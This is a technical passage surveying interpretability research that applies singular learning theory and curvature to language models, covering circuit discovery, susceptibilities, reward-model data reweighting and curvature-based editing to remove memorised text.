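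Wang and colleagues used the 3-million-parameter language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found stages. It has two layers with eight attention heads each. Two of the heads are previous-token heads, one attends to the current token, and two are induction heads. Wang and colleagues called the other 11 multigram heads, because removing them mostly harms the prediction of multigrams, which are common sequences of three or four tokens that need not be adjacent.

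The heads' estimates followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the heads by type from these curves alone, but the final estimates were not enough to cluster them with confidence. In the second layer, heads with higher final estimates had memorised more multigrams, while heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, had lower estimates. This fits the interpretation of λ as the amount of information needed to specify a component.

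The two induction heads had almost equal estimates on ordinary text, but one had a much higher estimate on code. When the researchers removed each head and looked for the predictions that worsened most, the examples for the head with the higher code estimate contained more punctuation and special characters.

The estimates also led to the discovery of a new circuit. Wang and colleagues measured the heads on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. From around the time of the dip in the whole-model estimate, between steps 6,500 and 8,500, the estimates for the first-layer multigram heads fell on this text relative to ordinary text. They guessed that these heads were shifting from predicting simple multigrams to supplying information to the second layer. To test this, they replaced the first-layer heads' outputs with averages, but only in the input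 to one second-layer head that matches brackets. Late in training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on unnested brackets.

The evidence came from the intervention, after the geometry had suggested where to look. The estimates don't need to be accurate to guide that search, and it doesn't matter whether the curves reflect degeneracy or ordinary curvature. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the estimates' values but have reason to trust their order.

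### A circuit identified by interventions alone

Ji and colleagues asked whether geometry agrees with mechanism in a pretrained billion-parameter model. They needed a mechanism established without geometry, and chose bracket matching because its algorithm is known. The algorithm keeps a stack of unclosed brackets, and the next closing bracket must match the most recent one. Quantities such as nesting depth therefore have exact values at every position.

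Pythia-1B can only partly do this task. With four types of bracket, its top prediction was correct in 59.5% of the places where a closing bracket came next. In 77% of its errors, it predicted an opening bracket, which is often also legal. Among the four closing brackets, it gave the correct one the highest probability 86% of the time.

To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues set the output of each of the 144 components to zero, one at a time. They then restored components to a disabled model until it recovered 80% of its normal preference for the correct bracket over a wrong one. They used further tests to assign 26 components to five stages.

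| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | all eight heads and the feed-forward block of layer 1 |
| Update the stack | feed-forward blocks of layers 2 to 6; three heads in layers 2 and 3 |
| Read which bracket type is needed | five heads in layers 8, 10 and 15 |
| Convert the type into a closing bracket | feed-forward block of layer 12 |
| Shape the final prediction | feed-forward blocks of layers 14 to 16 |

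They then looked for the directions in which these components write the token, the stack, the position and the answer. Together, the four subspaces take up 70 of the 2,048 dimensions in the model's internal state. Keeping only the parts of the components' outputs that lie in these subspaces preserved 76% of the preference for the correct bracket on new strings. Removing the 24 stack dimensions from the components that write them cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the model uses the stack directions to track brackets.

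One reason to expect a component's curvature and causal effect to grow together is that both depend on how strongly later layers respond to its output. The learning coefficient need not grow with them. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model predicts a number with unit variance and mean sθ, and training has set θ to 1. The coefficient is ½ for every s above zero, because the data constrain one parameter. Setting θ to zero changes the prediction by a KL divergence of s²/2, which can be very small or very large depending on s.

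### How much the geometry shows about each component

At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates ranked the 144 components much as their causal effects did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. A component's causal effect is the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and its predictions with that component's output set to zero. On natural text containing brackets, for which the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. Among 144 independent components, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in twenty. The agreement may therefore be specific to artificial strings.

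Ji and colleagues also compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints, after removing what the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step could explain. The table gives the median rank correlation over all components. The second column correlates each component's geometry with its own causal effect, and the third with the median effect of all components.

| Geometric quantity | Own causal effect | Median effect of all components |
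|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace (sum of the eigenvalues) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions at cutoff 10⁻⁶ | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when the output is scaled | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The correlation is 0.51 and is positive for 97% of components, and a second set of bracket strings gave a similar result. Pairing a component's trace with the effect of a random other component lowered the correlation to 0.26, and 82% of components showed some association beyond what such mismatched pairs produce. But a component's trace follows the model-wide trend as closely as it follows the component's own effect, so it can help show when causal effects are changing, but is a poor guide to which component is responsible.

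The quantity in the last row is the curvature of the KL divergence at g = 0 when a component's output is multiplied by 1 + g. Setting the output to zero corresponds to g = −1, so if the divergence were exactly quadratic in g, the causal effect would be half this curvature and the correlation would be 1. The measure is effectively a very small version of setting the output to zero. It takes little compute and needs no sampler, but it covers only one direction in the component's parameter space, so it does not measure degeneracy.

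The count of constrained directions is the measure closest to what singular learning theory is about. It followed causal changes fairly well in the 118 components outside the circuit (correlation 0.47), but hardly at all in the 26 inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues conclude that a circuit component gains influence along directions that are already constrained. These directions become steeper, which raises the trace but not the count. Their Lanczos runs could not reliably resolve the cutoff of 10⁻⁶, but this applies to both groups and does not obviously explain the difference. In the one circuit of this size with an independent description, the mechanism therefore grew mostly through a change in curvature.

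Groups of components are even harder to read from local geometry. The eight heads of the first layer can compensate for one another, so removing them all does far more damage than removing each one separately would suggest. Changes in the sum of their traces correlated with changes in the sum of their separate effects (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

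For pairs of components, Ji and colleagues measured a higher-order quantity, the part of the joint response that neither component can produce alone. Over training, this quantity's correlation with the extra effect of removing both components was between 0.14 and 0.16 for pairs in the circuit on three new sets of strings, and about 0.05 for other pairs. The difference is consistent but too small to identify interacting pairs reliably.

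### Susceptibilities

A refined coefficient uses only the average loss over the sampler's draws, but the same draws also show which losses rise and fall together. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this information to connect components with individual tokens of text.

Suppose the training data contained slightly more cases of a token y after a context x. The distribution of parameters around the checkpoint would shift, and so would the average of any quantity measured over it. The susceptibility is the rate of that shift, divided by the inverse temperature nβ. For a component C, it is

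χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L]

Here φ_C is the rise in the overall loss when only C's parameters vary, ℓ_xy is the loss on token y after context x, and L is the average loss. The formula follows because adding a share h of the new text multiplies the weight of each draw by exp(−nβh(ℓ_xy − L)), up to normalisation. Differentiating the average of φ_C at h = 0 gives −nβ times the covariance, which can be estimated without retraining the model.

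For example, suppose three equally likely draws of one head's parameters raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while ℓ_xy − L is 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The covariance is 0.033, so χ is −0.033. Changes to the head that worsen the model overall also worsen this prediction, which suggests that the head helps to make it. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average over all tokens, then say that the head expresses the token if the result is negative and suppresses it if the result is positive.

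The researchers computed these values for the 3-million-parameter model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, and used principal component analysis (PCA) to look for the main patterns. The first pattern was nearly the same for every head. It explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, and separated the starts of words from their ends. The second pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it gave positive values to exactly the five heads of the induction circuit and negative values to the other 11. Each layer's eight heads can be split into two groups in 127 ways, so a match in both layers is unlikely to be chance. The pattern also appeared in all four training runs they examined.

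The susceptibilities correlated very little with the loss on each token or with the effect of removing a head, so they don't simply duplicate either measure. Baker and colleagues name sampling quality as the main limitation and say the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood.

### Clusters of tokens in Pythia

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M. They took 780,000 tokens in context from 13 parts of the Pile and computed a list of susceptibilities for each, one per attention head. They then linked each token to those with similar lists and searched for groups with few links to tokens outside the group. This produced 510 clusters.

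Many clusters reflect a token's role. An asterisk used as a multiplication sign falls into a different cluster from one used as a formatting mark. The letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. A language model labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

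Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters. The features came from the larger Pythia-70M, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the match rate. The clusters also remained coherent when the researchers recomputed the susceptibilities with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas random groups of tokens did not. When they searched the larger models directly, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. Larger models should have learned more patterns, so the method probably loses resolution as models grow. The researchers suggest sampling difficulties may be one cause.

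These results show that susceptibilities contain organised information about text. The results are weaker evidence about mechanisms, because any good representation of a token's context might produce similar groups.

### Changing the training data of a reward model

*Patterning in Practice*, published in September 2026, provides the strongest practical test. Reward models, whose scores guide the training of other models, often prefer long or heavily formatted answers, whatever the content. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this with pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The correct answer is longer or more formatted in the easy pairs, and the incorrect answer is in the hard pairs. In the normal pairs, the styles match. A reward model built from Gemma 2 9B chose correctly in 87.6% of easy pairs but only 42.4% of hard ones, which is worse than chance.

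The researchers used susceptibilities in reverse, starting from the change they wanted:

1. Draw parameters near the trained reward model, and record the losses on the three groups of benchmark pairs and on the 74,508 training pairs.
2. Compute the covariances, which form a matrix with three rows and one column per training pair.
3. Choose a target, in this case a higher loss on easy pairs and a lower one on normal and hard pairs.
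4. Find the smallest reweighting of the training pairs that would produce the target to first order, and multiply it by a strength found by trial.
5. Train the reward model again on the reweighted data.

The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the roughly 5% of pairs that received negative weights. They computed susceptibilities only for the 9-billion-parameter model and reused the weights for three other models. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

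| Model | Hard | Normal | Easy | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +14.2 | −1.5 | −14.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −1.3 | −17.7 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −1.3 | −16.0 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −0.3 | −2.1 | −0.6 |

The Gemma models came to rely much less on style. They did not get better at judging content, since accuracy fell slightly where the styles matched, and the gains on hard pairs were about as large as the losses on easy ones. The best alternative published method, which suppresses formatting features while the model runs, gained up to 13.2 points on hard pairs and needs no training. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

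The weights also helped to explain a side effect, a 44.1-point fall in accuracy in the easy pairs on harmless requests that a model should answer. The researchers found 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a much shorter refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Resetting these weights to 1 reduced the fall to 13.3 points without weakening the main result. A more detailed target, with separate losses for five kinds of request, almost eliminated the fall, but gained less on hard pairs (10.2 points) and lost more on RewardBench 2 (4.3 points).

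The evaluation is not fully independent, because the researchers used RM-Bench as both the target and the main measure of success, and they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The transfer to a model three times larger is more persuasive, because it shows the weights captured something about the data.

### Whether the sampling has to be accurate

Elliott and Murfet (2026) explain in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* that the covariance formula holds exactly for any posterior, regular or singular. The formula requires draws from that posterior. If a chain stops too early, the covariance still shows which losses vary together over its draws, but it no longer exactly equals the response to a change in the data.

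This mattered little in the reward model experiment, because the calculation only had to supply a useful direction. *Patterning in Practice* acknowledges that the relation between its draws and the intended distribution is not under good theoretical control, and that the reweighting was far too strong for a first-order calculation. But a simple reweighting by answer length did much worse, so the draws contained more than a preference for short answers. Retraining also tested the result directly, which cannot be done for the learning coefficient of a large model.

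Accurate local sampling may discard some of the signal. As Pythia-1B learned to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket, estimates from Ji and colleagues' samplers that left the local region tracked the change with a correlation of 0.46, but none of their local measures did. They think the samplers that left the region mainly detect a trend shared across the model, so these estimates provide little information about any single component.

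### Whether the loss has to be degenerate

At a regular minimum, Elliott and Murfet show, the susceptibility of most quantities reduces to a classical influence function. This statistic estimates how an additional training example would change a fitted model, and uses the inverse of the Hessian:

χ ≈ −(1/nβ) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_xy

In principle, the covariance has an advantage over the inverse Hessian because it still exists when the Hessian has zero eigenvalues and cannot be inverted. But the sampler's localization γ has the same effect as adding γ/(nβ) to every Hessian eigenvalue before inverting, and people who compute influence functions for neural networks commonly add such a constant anyway. With the same constant, the two methods would agree for a quadratic loss, however many directions were flat.

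The formula above does not cover the component losses that Baker and colleagues used, because the gradient of the loss is zero at a minimum. Elliott and Murfet calculate the next term. They argue that an exactly quadratic loss would contain no structural information, and they take the patterns that Baker and colleagues found as direct evidence of higher-order terms.

A small example casts doubt on this. Suppose a model has one parameter w, half of all tokens have loss w², and the other half have loss that does not depend on w. The average loss is ½w², which is exactly quadratic and regular. With t = nβ and negligible localization, w has variance 1/t, and the susceptibility is −1/(2t²) for the first kind of token and +1/(2t²) for the second, so the two kinds separate perfectly. Elliott and Murfet's formula includes this contribution, but they set it aside because it averages to zero over all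 tokens, even though it can differ between tokens. Clusters of susceptibilities can therefore arise because tokens depend on different parameters, without degeneracy or higher-order terms.

### Editing a model by its curvature

Some tools use curvature without using singular learning theory. In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues used it to separate memorised text from more general abilities in the weights of language models and image models. They used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix separately. Let a be the input to the matrix and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. K-FAC replaces the matrix's block of curvature with the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, the averages of aaᵀ and ggᵀ. If these have eigenvalues λ_i and μ_j, the weights divide into simple components with curvatures λ_iμ_j.

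The edit removes the components with the lowest curvature. A mechanism used on many inputs adds curvature on all of them. A direction used for one memorised passage may be steep on that passage but almost flat on average, because a passage that makes up a millionth of the text contributes only a millionth of its curvature to the average.

The edited language models recited much less memorised text, including passages that the researchers had not targeted. The edit suppressed such recitation better than a recent unlearning method and did less damage to general text prediction. The models largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions from a supplied text, but they became consistently worse at arithmetic and recalling facts. Merullo and colleagues suggest that these last two tasks depend on specialised directions in the weights even when the model has not memorised the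 question.

The nearly flat directions that the edit removed belong to the long tail of small eigenvalues. They contained facts and arithmetic, so counting them as unused would miss part of what the model has learned. The method also doesn't need a precise spectrum. K-FAC ranks components well enough for the edit to work even though it ignores the curvature between layers, which is substantial in language models.

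### A basis built from degeneracy

In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues tried to base interpretability on degeneracy. They reasoned that if many changes in the parameters leave a network's behaviour the same, the parameters contain arbitrary choices that obscure the network's structure. A description unaffected by those choices should be easier to understand.

They identified three sources of such freedom inside a network. The activations in a layer may be linearly dependent, the gradients passed back to a layer may be linearly dependent, and several ReLU neurons may be active on exactly the same inputs. Their "interaction basis" handles the first two by describing each layer's activations in new coordinates and dropping the directions that never vary or have no effect on later layers.

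A companion paper tested a version called the Local Interaction Basis, which also lines up the coordinates of neighbouring layers so that each feature affects as few others as possible. In networks trained on modular addition or small images, it found features with sparser interactions than PCA did. In language models it brought no substantial improvement, and its developers concluded that it was not applicable to large language models in its current form.

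One possible reason is that the measured spectra have no gap. If few directions are exactly unused, the method must drop nearly unused ones, and the result depends on a cutoff. Another possible reason, unrelated to degeneracy, is that a language model may store more features than the layer has dimensions. A basis for the layer would then have too few elements to give each feature its own coordinate.
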